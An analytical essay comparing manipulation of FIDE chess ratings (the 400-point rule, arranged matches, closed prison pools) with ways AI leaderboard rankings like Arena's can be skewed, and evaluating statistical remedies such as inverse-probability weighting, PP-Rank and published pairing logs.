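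FIDE updates ratings game by game, as Elo did, instead of fitting all the games jointly. As a result, some of the ways players have gained from choosing their opponents have no equivalent in an arena.

### The 400-point rule

FIDE looks up each game's expected score in a table of rating gaps. Its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) set K, the multiplier in Elo's formula, at 10 for players who have reached 2400.

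For many years FIDE counted any rating gap above 400 points as 400. This capped the favourite's expected score at 0.92, so a win raised the favourite's rating by at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score in FIDE's table | Points for a win, gap capped at 400 | Points for a win, full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
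| 500 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 700 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Over 735 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0 |

With the cap, the favourite lost 4.2 points for a draw against a much weaker player and 9.2 for a loss. The favourite therefore gained points on average only by scoring more than 92%, which very strong players do. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, gives figures from Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scored 96.5%.

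At that rate, a favourite scores about 12.5 points in 13 games. With the cap, the expected total is about 12, so the favourite gains 5 rating points. With the full gap, it is close to 13, so the favourite loses 5. Sonas thought a cap of 500 or 600 points might fit better. By the same arithmetic, this favourite's rating would barely change with a 500-point cap and would fall by between 2 and 3 points with a 600-point cap.

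The players in those 199 games had little reason to look for weak opponents. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that the cap applied to only one game per player in each tournament from January 2022 to February 2024. FIDE restored it for every game in March 2024.

### Nakamura in Louisiana and Iowa

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, wanted the place in the 2026 Candidates that FIDE reserved for a highly rated player. According to SparkChess' *fide grand swisses and nakamuras path to the candidates*, the place went to the player with the highest average rating over the six monthly lists from August 2025 to January 2026, provided they had played at least 40 rated games in about a year. Nakamura said he had no time for long tournaments and earned much more from streaming than from playing chess.

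He entered small events instead. At the end of August he won all seven games at the Louisiana State Championship, a $3,000 event, and six of them counted towards the 22 he still needed, according to *Nakamura Wins Louisiana State Championship, Edges Closer To Candidates* (2025). A week later he won all five games at the Iowa Open. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that none of his opponents in the 11 rated games was rated above 2250, and that he gained nine points, which matches 11 wins at 0.8 points each (8.8). A favourite who scored 96.5% in such games would have gained about 5 points on average, so the other 4 or so came from winning every game.

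The same report says that Nakamura wanted to play more games rather than gain rating points. The minimum of 40 games presumably exists to stop players from relying on an old rating, but it gave a leading player a reason to look for short, easy tournaments.

On 29 September FIDE announced that it was removing the cap from 1 October for "players rated 2650 and above", about 70 people. Under the new wording, "the difference between ratings shall be used in all cases" for these players. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, wrote that Nakamura had triggered the change, but that at least five other players at this level had regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024 and 2025 (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, 2025).

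At his next event, in Canada, Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 and lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Under the old rule, his rating would have stayed about the same if all six opponents were rated at least 400 points below him. He later played in the 2026 Candidates, according to ChessStats' *Nakamura, Hikaru*.

The change has an odd effect at the threshold. In Sonas's example of 13 games against very weak opponents, a player rated 2649 would gain 5 points and one rated 2650 would lose 5 for the same results. Grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja objected that a good rating system should not predict a loss of points for the favourites. Grandmaster David Howell argued that the rule would hurt players who earn their living in open tournaments. He preferred a minimum average rating for opponents, applied only to Candidates qualification. Sutovsky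 acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations but argued that it did not need them.

FIDE has a different rule for rapid and blitz games. Since December 2024 it has not rated them when the players are 600 or more points apart and either is rated above 2600. Its software did not apply the rule until September 2025, and Oleksandr Bortnyk, one of the world's best blitz players, lost points in the correction. Sutovsky said that most of Bortnyk's gains had come from hundreds of games against players nearly 1,000 points weaker. Bortnyk replied that he had played in the tournaments available to him in the United States.

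Both may be right, because a player's motive doesn't affect the calculation. Leaving out games with large rating gaps is less harmful than leaving out surprising results, since FIDE knows the gap before play begins.

### Matches arranged for a qualifying place

In December 2023 the French grandmaster Alireza Firouzja needed a few more rating points to overtake Wesley So for the place in the 2024 Candidates Tournament awarded by rating. Organisers in his home town, Chartres, set up matches for him against three veterans with an average rating of 2497. On the first day, FIDE said it could refuse to rate the event and would investigate before deciding. Firouzja scored 5.5 out of 6 and gained 5.6 points, but finished just short of So.

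He then won all seven games at an open tournament in Rouen. McGourty (2023), in *Firouzja Overtakes Wesley So To Grab Candidates Rating Spot*, reports that this gained him another 8.3 points and put him seven points ahead, enough to keep the place even without the Chartres matches. Users in the English chess forum thread *2024 Candidates qualification revised process* (2023) noticed that the Chartres matches had disappeared from FIDE's public list of rated events.

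The 400-point rule had little to do with this. At the rating gaps in Chartres, a strong player's expected gain is about zero, but results vary, and Firouzja needed only one good run before the deadline. A player in that position can keep entering events and stop once ahead. The rating at that point is too high on average, as it is when a developer stops after a win. Firouzja, however, risked his lead by playing his last game in Rouen after he had already passed So.

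FIDE's response has a statistical weakness, because a federation that decides whether to rate an event after seeing the games can base its decision on the results. Few people would have asked FIDE to discard the Chartres matches if Firouzja had lost points there. Advance registration avoids this problem, and FIDE hurriedly extended the notice period from three days to 30 for events with a player rated above 2700. The new rule did not affect the Rouen tournament, which its organisers had registered in early November.

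For the 2026 Candidates, FIDE switched to the six-month average rating. According to FIDE's *Changes to qualification paths for the Candidates Tournament*, this was meant to rule out "last chance" tournaments in December. A gain of 8.3 points in December would add about 1.4 to the average, because it would count in only one of the six monthly lists. For the 2028 tournament, FIDE has removed the rating place.

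Ding Liren's case in 2022 was different because he did not need to gain rating points. He already had the highest rating among the possible replacements for a banned player. He lacked the required 30 games, and played 26 in about a month, according to FIDE's *Road to Candidates* (2022). Chessdom reported that the Chinese Chess Association organised events for him.

### A rating from inside a prison

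Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia, organised chess in prison and played many rated games against other inmates. By 1996 his United States Chess Federation rating was about 2700, the second highest in the country, although hardly any of his opponents came from outside the prison. Critics accused him of arranging results to inflate other inmates' ratings before he played them. He denied it and said he had warned the federation about the problem himself.

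Such inflation can happen without cheating. A strong player's rating tends to settle above the opponents' ratings by the true difference in skill. If newcomers whose true level is 1000 start at 1500, a player 400 points better will settle at 1900 instead of 1400. If later newcomers then get their first ratings from games against inmates who are already overrated, the error passes to each new group. Games against outsiders would reveal the error, but a closed pool has almost none.

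FIDE describes a related problem in chess, where some events are designed to move rating points from older players, with a K of 10 or 20, to younger ones, with a K of 40. If two such players have equal ratings and the younger one wins, the younger player gains 20 points, while an older player with a K of 10 loses only 5. The pair's total rises by 15 points, even if the result was pure chance. FIDE refuses such events when it detects them in advance and otherwise removes them from the rating system. Since May 2024, people who suspect that organisers have set up a tournament to benefit a player have been able to report it on a FIDE form (FIDE, 2024).

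### What carries over to an arena

A joint Bradley-Terry fit has no cap and no K-factor. If a model wins 969 of 1,000 battles against opponents rated 600 points lower, its rating does not change, because the fit predicts that many wins. Nakamura's nine points and the transfer of points from older to younger players both depend on features that the joint fit lacks.

A joint fit can still rate a closed pool of players too high or too low. If the Bradley-Terry model held and the inmates' strengths stayed constant, the fit would have correctly estimated the gaps between Bloodgood and the other inmates, whenever each of them arrived. But the level of the whole group would have depended on a few games against outsiders, as with any group that rarely plays others.

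Poor fit at large rating gaps also affects arena ratings, but it lowers the favourite's rating. In Sonas's games, the gap was always more than 600 points, and the favourites scored 96.5%. The curve that arenas use predicts at least 97% at such gaps, and about 99% at 800 points. Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles against equals and 96.5% against models 800 points weaker, with half its battles against each group. If the opponents' ratings are held fixed, the model's rating comes out about 17 points lower than if it had met only equals.

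Careless voting could have a similar effect in an arena. If one visitor in ten voted at random, even a perfect model would win only 95% of its battles. A developer would then want to avoid weak opponents, whereas the 400-point rule gave chess players a reason to seek them out. The effect is probably small among leading models, which have similar ratings, and larger for a strong model that the platform often pairs with old ones.

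Perfect scores are a problem in both systems. FIDE calls the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and lists it as 800 points in its table. For a newcomer's first rating, it adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, much like the imaginary games Newman describes. A newcomer who wins five games against opponents averaging 1700 enters the list at about 2040. FIDE also ignores a newcomer's first event if the player scores zero. This removes only bad results, so it raises first ratings slightly.

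### How chess limits the choice of opponents

In a round robin everyone plays everyone, so a player cannot choose opponents once the field is fixed. Most open tournaments are too large for this and use the Swiss system. In the first round, the stronger half of the field usually plays the weaker half. After that, the organisers pair players with the same score who have not yet met, so a player who keeps winning meets other winners.

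Firouzja's path in Rouen was typical. His first opponent was rated 1686, but he later had to beat players rated 2562 and 2634. By FIDE's table, those two wins earned him 5.7 of the 8.3 rating points he gained. The Swiss system could not pair Nakamura with strong players in Iowa, because the event had none.

Some tournament formats leave more room for choosing opponents. In a Scheveningen event, each member of one team plays every member of the other and nobody plays a teammate. FIDE's *Formats to be used in title tournaments* (2024) excluded this format and the related Schiller format from events where players can earn results towards a title, on the grounds that the two sides play under different conditions and have different motives.

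For the FIDE Circuit, a season-long ranking that can also qualify players for the Candidates, FIDE has required eligible events to include players from at least three national federations. No more than half of the leading players may come from one federation, though national championships are exempt from both conditions. Rules like these link national pools. FIDE's 2026–27 rules also set minimum numbers of players and rounds, set rating thresholds, and require advance notice.

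| Rule in chess | What it prevents | What players or organisers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Choosing opponents within the event | Choose a convenient field |
| Swiss pairing | Avoiding other players who are winning | Enter events without strong players |
| Minimum number of games | Relying on an old rating | Make up the number with easy games |
| Advance registration | Arranging an event once the required score is known | Enter an event that someone else registered earlier |
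| Players from several federations | Closed national pools | Invite weak players from abroad |
| Rating every game that starts | Deleting losses | Leave an event early |

AI developers on Arena can't choose opponents as freely as chess players can, because the platform draws the pairs, but they have more control over which results the public sees. FIDE normally rates any game in which both players have made a move, and each player has one identity number, registered through a national federation. An AI developer can test several unreleased variants on Arena and keep only the best result, which Firouzja could not have done at Rouen by entering under ten names.

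## Pairing rules and weights that would protect the ratings

Chess organisers limit a player's choice of opponents by fixing the field or the pairing method in advance. An arena can instead draw every pair at random and record each pair's probability of being drawn, which lets it show popular models more often and correct the ratings for this afterwards.

The correction has three requirements. The platform must draw each pair at random and record the probability it used. Every pair must keep a minimum probability of being drawn, however old or weak the two models are. And no platform, developer or voter may discard a result after seeing it. A platform can control the draw through its software, but it has much less control over whether a visitor votes.

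### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting counts each vote in proportion to one divided by its pair probability. For every model i, the fitted strengths must then satisfy

```
sum over votes t that involve i of
    [ 1 / P(pair t) ] × [ result(t) − predicted win rate(t) ] = 0
```

where the result is 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses. Without the first bracket, this is Zermelo's own condition. With it, every pair contributes equally on average. The probability may change in response to earlier votes, as long as the platform records the value in force at each battle.

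Suppose A and C meet a tenth as often as each of the other pairs in the 60% cycle. An unweighted fit then puts A 105 points ahead of C. With 2,100 votes, the weights change the totals as follows.

| Pair | Pair probability | Result | Weight | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10/21 | 600–400 | 2.1 | 1,260–840 |
| B against C | 10/21 | 600–400 | 2.1 | 1,260–840 |
| C against A | 1/21 | 60–40 | 21 | 1,260–840 |

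Each model now has 2,100 weighted wins and 2,100 weighted losses, so all three get the same rating. But if the platform never pairs A with C, there are no votes between them to weight, and A stays 141 points ahead of C. Votes on the other two pairs are evidence of how A would do against C only if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

Arena's weighting therefore keeps scores unbiased only if every pair of models has a nonzero chance of being sampled, although Arena claims it does so at any sampling probabilities. Arena requires every battle to include a public model, so two unreleased variants can never meet. This does little harm, since the public ranking leaves out unreleased models. Retirement matters more, because a new model can never meet a retired one. A platform can avoid this problem by defining its ratings only over the models still in rotation.

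A weight may depend on the pair, the prompt and earlier votes, but not on which model wins. Harmonic weighting breaks this rule, so it can't correct for uneven pairing.

If the platform uses the prompt to choose the pair, the weights should depend on the prompt too. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, and A beats B on 80% of those and 40% of the rest, which is 60% overall. If the platform shows the pair on 30% of coding prompts and 10% of the others, three quarters of the pair's votes are about coding, and A wins 70% of the votes. Giving all the pair's votes the same weight leaves that figure at 70%. Weights of 1/0.3 for votes on coding prompts and 1/0.1 for the others bring it back to 60%.

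The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, divides each battle's weight by the probability of sampling its pair, whereas Arena's changelog describes weights based on how often battles appear. Observed frequencies are a reasonable substitute for sampling probabilities in a large record. If Arena counts only battles with votes, weights based on those frequencies also restore the influence of pairs on which visitors often skip voting. But these weights would not correct for selection by prompt, and they don't remove the bias in short records.

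### The price in votes

Weighting makes ratings noisier when some pairs are scarce. In the table above, the weighted fit puts A and C level, with a standard error of about 24 points. The standard error would be about 11 points if the same 2,100 votes were spread evenly. The unweighted fit has a standard error of about 15 points, but it puts A and C 105 points apart.

An arena with 300 models has 44,850 pairs to cover, so 5 million votes spread evenly come to about 111 per pair. This scale is realistic. The service Arena launched in February 2026 to send each prompt to a suitable model is based on more than 5 million votes, and Hays and colleagues put the typical number of votes per pair on Arena at tens to hundreds.

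With 111 votes, the standard error of an evenly matched pair's win rate is about 5 percentage points, or 33 rating points. A model's overall rating has a standard error of only about 2 points, because it combines about 33,000 votes against 299 opponents.

Covering every pair equally on every kind of prompt would take far more votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorts Arena prompts into 30 groups. With 300 models, 5 million votes spread evenly would give each pair fewer than four votes per group.

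Drawing evenly from all 300 models would also be worse for visitors, because only about 7% of battles would include a top-ten model. The platform could instead draw a fixed share of battles evenly and use the rest to pair the top ten with one another. The table shows the effect with 5 million votes and, for simplicity, evenly matched models.

| Share of battles drawn evenly | Votes on a rarely shown pair | Standard error of a typical rating | Battles with a top-ten model |
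|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 111 | 2 points | 7% |
| 50% | 56 | 3 points | 53% |
| 10% | 11 | 6 points | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 19 points | 99% |

Choosing pairs evenly for half the battles seems like a good compromise. It makes a typical rating only about 40% less precise, and more than half of all battles include a leading model.

Under the weighted fit, the leaders' ratings gain little precision from their extra battles. At a 10% share, any two of the top ten have met about 100,000 times, and an unweighted fit would estimate the gap between them to within about half a point. The weighted fit has a standard error of about 8 points because it weights results against all 299 opponents equally, and each leader has only about 11 votes against each of 290 of them.

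Weighting therefore protects against a false model, but it can add more error than the false model is likely to cause. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for family resemblance, for example, moved Arena's ratings by only about 2 points on average. A weighted fit this noisy would usually add more error to the gap between two leaders than it removed, although such lopsided pairing might also cause a larger bias than they found. A platform could publish both the weighted and unweighted fits. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, they differ only by chance, so a difference well beyond the margin of error would be evidence that the choice of pairs is affecting the ratings.

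### Adding an AI judge to human votes

The most detailed method for reducing this premium is PP-Rank, by Sargent and colleagues. It starts from the weighted fit and adds predictions from an AI judge, a model that estimates which answer a person would prefer. PP-Rank always estimates the Bradley-Terry strengths that best fit human preferences when every pair has equal weight and prompts come from one unchanging population, so the platform can change its pairing rule without changing what the ratings measure.

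The judge predicts preferences on a large pool of prompts that no person has voted on. Human votes then correct its mistakes. For the win rate of one pair, the calculation is roughly

```
estimate = λ × average judge prediction on the pool
         + average over all battles of
           [ (vote − λ × judge prediction) / P(pair) ]
```

where battles between other models add zero to the second average. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge.

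Suppose λ is 1 and people prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the judge's average prediction is 70%. In the battles people voted on, the votes average 10 percentage points below the judge's predictions, so the correction lowers the estimate to 60%. If the judge predicts votes well, the differences between votes and predictions vary less than the votes themselves. This helps most with rarely shown pairs, because their large weights then multiply smaller differences.

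PP-Rank sets λ from the data, so that λ is close to 1 for a perfect judge and close to 0 for a useless one. In large samples, PP-Rank's total variance is never higher than that of the weighted fit with human votes alone.

To guarantee a minimum probability, Sargent and colleagues mix the platform's preferred rule with an even draw:

```
P(pair) = minimum
        + (1 − number of pairs × minimum) × P(pair under preferred rule)
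```

If a tenth of battles are chosen at random with equal odds for every pair of 300 models, each pair has at least about a 1 in 450,000 chance of being picked for any given battle. The rule for the other battles can favour cheap models, popular models or close matches. As votes come in, PP-Rank estimates how far it can lower this minimum chance without becoming less precise than the method that uses only human votes.

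But it can't lower the minimum to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can learn the pair's win rate at the usual speed, where quadrupling the battles halves the error. If the probability after t battles is 1/√t, for example, the pair has about 2,000 votes after a million battles and 4,000 after four million. The estimate still converges, but quadrupling the battles cuts its error by only 29%. An imperfect AI judge does not change this, because human votes contain some randomness that it cannot predict.

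### Coverage and cost in simulations

The main experiment ranked ten models using about 64,000 prompts, the models' stored answers, and scores from ten AI judges, which the researchers averaged into a single judge score. The data set has no human votes on pairs, so a separate scoring model supplied the votes. Each run used 10,000 battles and another 30,000 prompts with only judge scores.

Sargent and colleagues compared four pairing rules that each drew 10% of battles evenly. They calculated a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the two models in each of the 45 pairs, and reported how often the interval contained the true gap for the worst pair.

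| Rule for the other 90% of battles | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair two of the five top-rated models | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Favour pairs with close ratings | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Adaptive rule from *Chatbot Arena* | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Triple weight for models in the top 30% | 72% | 88% | 88% |

The votes here come from a scoring model and stand in for human votes. The unweighted fit did well only under the *Chatbot Arena* rule, which spreads battles almost evenly. The last rule is modelled on Arena's practice of showing leading models more often, and makes two leaders nine times as likely to meet as two lower-ranked models. Under that rule, the unweighted interval for the worst pair missed the true gap in 28% of runs. These failures depend on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits the scoring model's choices. It may fit human votes better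 or worse.

When an estimate relied entirely on the AI judge, its intervals never contained the true gap for the worst pair under any of the four rules. AI judgements are therefore useful only with enough human votes to correct them.

When the platform mostly paired the top five models, PP-Rank's mean squared error was 36% lower than that of the weighted fit without a judge. Collecting about 55% more human votes would give a similar reduction. PP-Rank recovered the exact order of the ten models in 36% of runs, compared with 29% for the weighted fit.

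Another test measured how often each method could confirm which model was best. With even pairing and no judge, the weighted fit succeeded in 38% of runs. Assigning most battles to models that might still be first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. Adaptive pairing can therefore help even when every pair counts equally, as long as it also pairs the leading candidates with a wide range of opponents.

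Sargent and colleagues measured savings by simulating four models that cost $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The preferred rule always paired the two cheapest.

| Correlation between the judge's predictions and true preference rates | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Precision was the same as without the judge, or slightly better. The 53% saving requires a perfect judge, and a decent one saves much less. The large price differences also increase the savings, which come from showing the $40 model less often. The costs cover only the answers shown to voters, but PP-Rank also needs answers from every model on the extra prompts. If 300 models answered 30,000 prompts, they would produce 9 million answers, almost as many as 5 million battles do.

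AI judges also have biases. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgements when shown the same two answers in both orders. Averaging the two orders removes this preference but makes the judge look less responsive to quality than it is. In PP-Rank, such a bias would mainly reduce the savings, because human votes correct the average error.

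### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind PP-Rank require the platform to choose each pair without knowing how the visitor will vote. They also require every pair's probability of being chosen to stay above a fixed minimum and to converge over time. A platform can meet these conditions while the list of models stays the same, but each new model changes the probabilities again.

Other assumptions are outside the platform's control. Preferences must not drift, and prompts must come from the same population throughout, but the mix of languages at Arena has changed considerably. Every battle must also produce a vote, so the theory does not cover visitors who leave without voting. The intervals are valid for only one planned look at the results.

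The experiments had at most ten models, and none used new human votes. They are good evidence that weighting corrects for uneven pairing under controlled conditions, but weaker evidence about how much of a burden it would be for an arena with hundreds of models.

### Round robins and sparse schedules

A full round robin makes weights unnecessary and ranks models in order of average win rate, but it requires many votes for each new model. To meet every opponent 100 times in a field of 300, a new model needs 29,900 votes, about 30 times Arena's minimum for listing. Drawing all pairs with equal probability gives nearly equal vote counts and avoids having to repeat every battle that ends without a vote, as a strict schedule would require. At an average of 111 votes per pair, about 95% of pairs would have between 91 and 132.

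*A Statistical Model for Chess Tournaments with Draws* (2026) proposes a virtual round robin instead. It fits a model of wins and draws to the games played, then ranks players by their expected score against the whole field. In the 2011 European Team Championship, where 38 teams played nine rounds each, this moved Bulgaria from seventh place to third and Hungary from third to sixth. The page calls such a ranking independent of the pairing system, which holds only if the fitted model is right. In the 60% cycle without games between A and C, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A first, so A would also win the virtual round robin.

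Even complete results for every pair can hide differences between voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with two populations choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Each pair of models has the same win rate in both populations. A top-three list of a, b and c includes the favourite of everyone in the second population, but for 40% of the first it contains only their three lowest-ranked models. No pairing rule or weight can distinguish the two populations from pooled results, so the platform would have to ask the same person for several votes.

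A balanced incomplete design puts the models into small groups. For example, seven models fit into seven groups of three so that every pair appears together exactly once. An arena could show three answers to each prompt and ask the visitor to rank them, which gives three pairwise results per prompt. Visitors would have 50% more to read, and more of them might leave.

With two answers per battle, an arena can use a sparse schedule in which each model meets the same number of opponents. If each of 300 models meets 20 others, there are 3,000 pairs, and 5 million votes would give each pair about 1,670. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, standard errors under a random schedule of this kind are only about 3% larger than under a full round robin.

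When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, the ratings depend on which 20 opponents each AI model meets. The platform can reduce this dependence by drawing a new random schedule every week. After a year, fewer than 3% of pairs would not have met, and no pair would have been excluded in advance.

### A fixed panel of reference opponents

One rule is to have every new model play the same panel of, say, 20 reference models, with the same number of votes in each pairing. A model's score is its average win rate against the panel. Because the panel is fixed, a developer cannot raise a model's score by entering other models that it beats easily.

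The ratings then depend heavily on the choice of panel. If B is the only reference model in the 60% cycle, A and C never meet, and A again finishes 141 points ahead of C. A large, varied panel makes such extreme results less likely, but somebody still has to choose it. Developers could also test their variants against the panel privately and tune them to beat it.

Panels also become less useful as new models improve. Once new models are 400 points stronger than the panel, a vote between them gives only a third as much information as a vote on an even match, so the platform needs three times as many votes for the same precision. Replacing a few reference models at a time would keep the panel useful, as long as the platform pairs old and new members often enough to link their scores. Open-weight models suit this role because the platform can keep running the same version.

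### Rules aimed at developers

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. One natural remedy is to give every developer an equal share of battles. If 40 developers share 5 million battles, with two models in each battle, every developer gets 250,000 appearances. A developer with one model would get all 250,000 for that model, while a developer with 25 models would get 10,000 for each.

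This spreads prompts and votes more fairly between companies, but it can increase the reward for entering copies. If a developer enters ten equally good models with 10,000 votes each, the highest of their scores is about 5 points too high on average. If the ten share 10,000 votes, it is about 17 points too high. The platform would therefore need to withhold each model's score until the model had a large minimum number of votes. A developer could also get a larger share by entering models through another company.

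Counting only votes cast after a model's release removes the luck of a private test and discards few votes. Arena's changelog lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026. If each had come from a private test with 2,000 votes, this rule would have discarded 26,000 votes, or about 0.3% of the votes on that leaderboard.

The fresh-vote rule works only if the platform fixes the required number of votes in advance and publishes the score whatever it is. Otherwise a developer could wait until the score happened to be high, or withdraw a model that scored badly. Even under these conditions, developers could still choose the best of their variants or release several copies of a model, although the self-ranking remedy proposed by Hays and colleagues would deal with the copies.

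### Published pairing logs

A useful log would list every battle the platform started, with the time, the two models, the probability of choosing that pair, any vote, and the reason for any removal. It could use code names for unreleased models and omit prompts to protect visitors' privacy. Outsiders could then check whether pairs appeared as often as their recorded probabilities imply, and how many variants a developer tested.

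Arena has published parts of such a record, including the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released. The company's sample code needs only the names of the two models and the winner to fit ratings to these conversations, so researchers can repeat the fit with weights based on counts. Without the pair probabilities, researchers such as Moondra and colleagues, who applied inverse-probability weights to Arena's votes, probably had to estimate them from the data.

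A log would also let readers calculate how far missing votes could have shifted a rating. Suppose a model wins half of its recorded battles against equal opponents, but 10% of all its battles have no vote. Its true win rate is 45% if it would have lost every missing battle and 55% if it would have won them all. Its rating could be wrong by up to 35 points in either direction. The real error is probably much smaller, but the recorded votes alone can't prove it.

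Paid raters who had to vote on every battle could supply better evidence. Detecting a false lead of 9 points, as in the earlier example where fans skipped their favourite's losses, would take about 6,000 such battles for one model. The raters' tastes and prompts would also have to resemble those of ordinary visitors.

Publishing the log requires no extra votes, but it can help manipulators. Publishing it a few months late would make it less useful to them and still allow an audit.

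### Which rule stops which kind of selection

| Rule | Selection by the platform | Selection by developers | Selection by voters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw with a minimum probability and weights | Stops uneven pairing from distorting ratings | Leaves private tests and clones | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | Noisier ratings and some battles between weak models |
| PP-Rank | Stops the same distortion with fewer unpopular battles | Leaves private tests and clones | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | Extra answers and AI judging |
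| Full round robin | Stops adaptive pairing | Leaves private tests, and clones still change the field | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | About 30,000 votes per newcomer, and few leading models for visitors to see |
| Sparse schedule, redrawn by lot | Stops deliberate choice of opponents | Leaves private tests and clones | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | About 3% larger standard errors with 20 opponents |
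| Fixed reference panel | Leaves the choice of panel | Stops developers from adding easy opponents, but leaves lucky copies | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | Up to three times the votes if the panel falls 400 points behind |
| Equal sampling across developers | Stops favouritism between companies | Can make lucky copies more rewarding | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | Noisier ratings for developers with many models |
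| Fresh votes only | Leaves uneven pairing | Stops luck in private tests from carrying over | Leaves skipped votes and skewed prompts | About 2,000 votes per tested model |
| Published pairing logs | Exposes uneven pairing and removed votes | Exposes the number of private tests | Shows how many votes are missing, but not who would have won | No votes, but some help to manipulators |
| Paid raters who must vote | Leaves uneven pairing | Leaves private tests and clones | Stops skipping among the raters | About 6,000 paid battles to detect a 9-point error in one rating |
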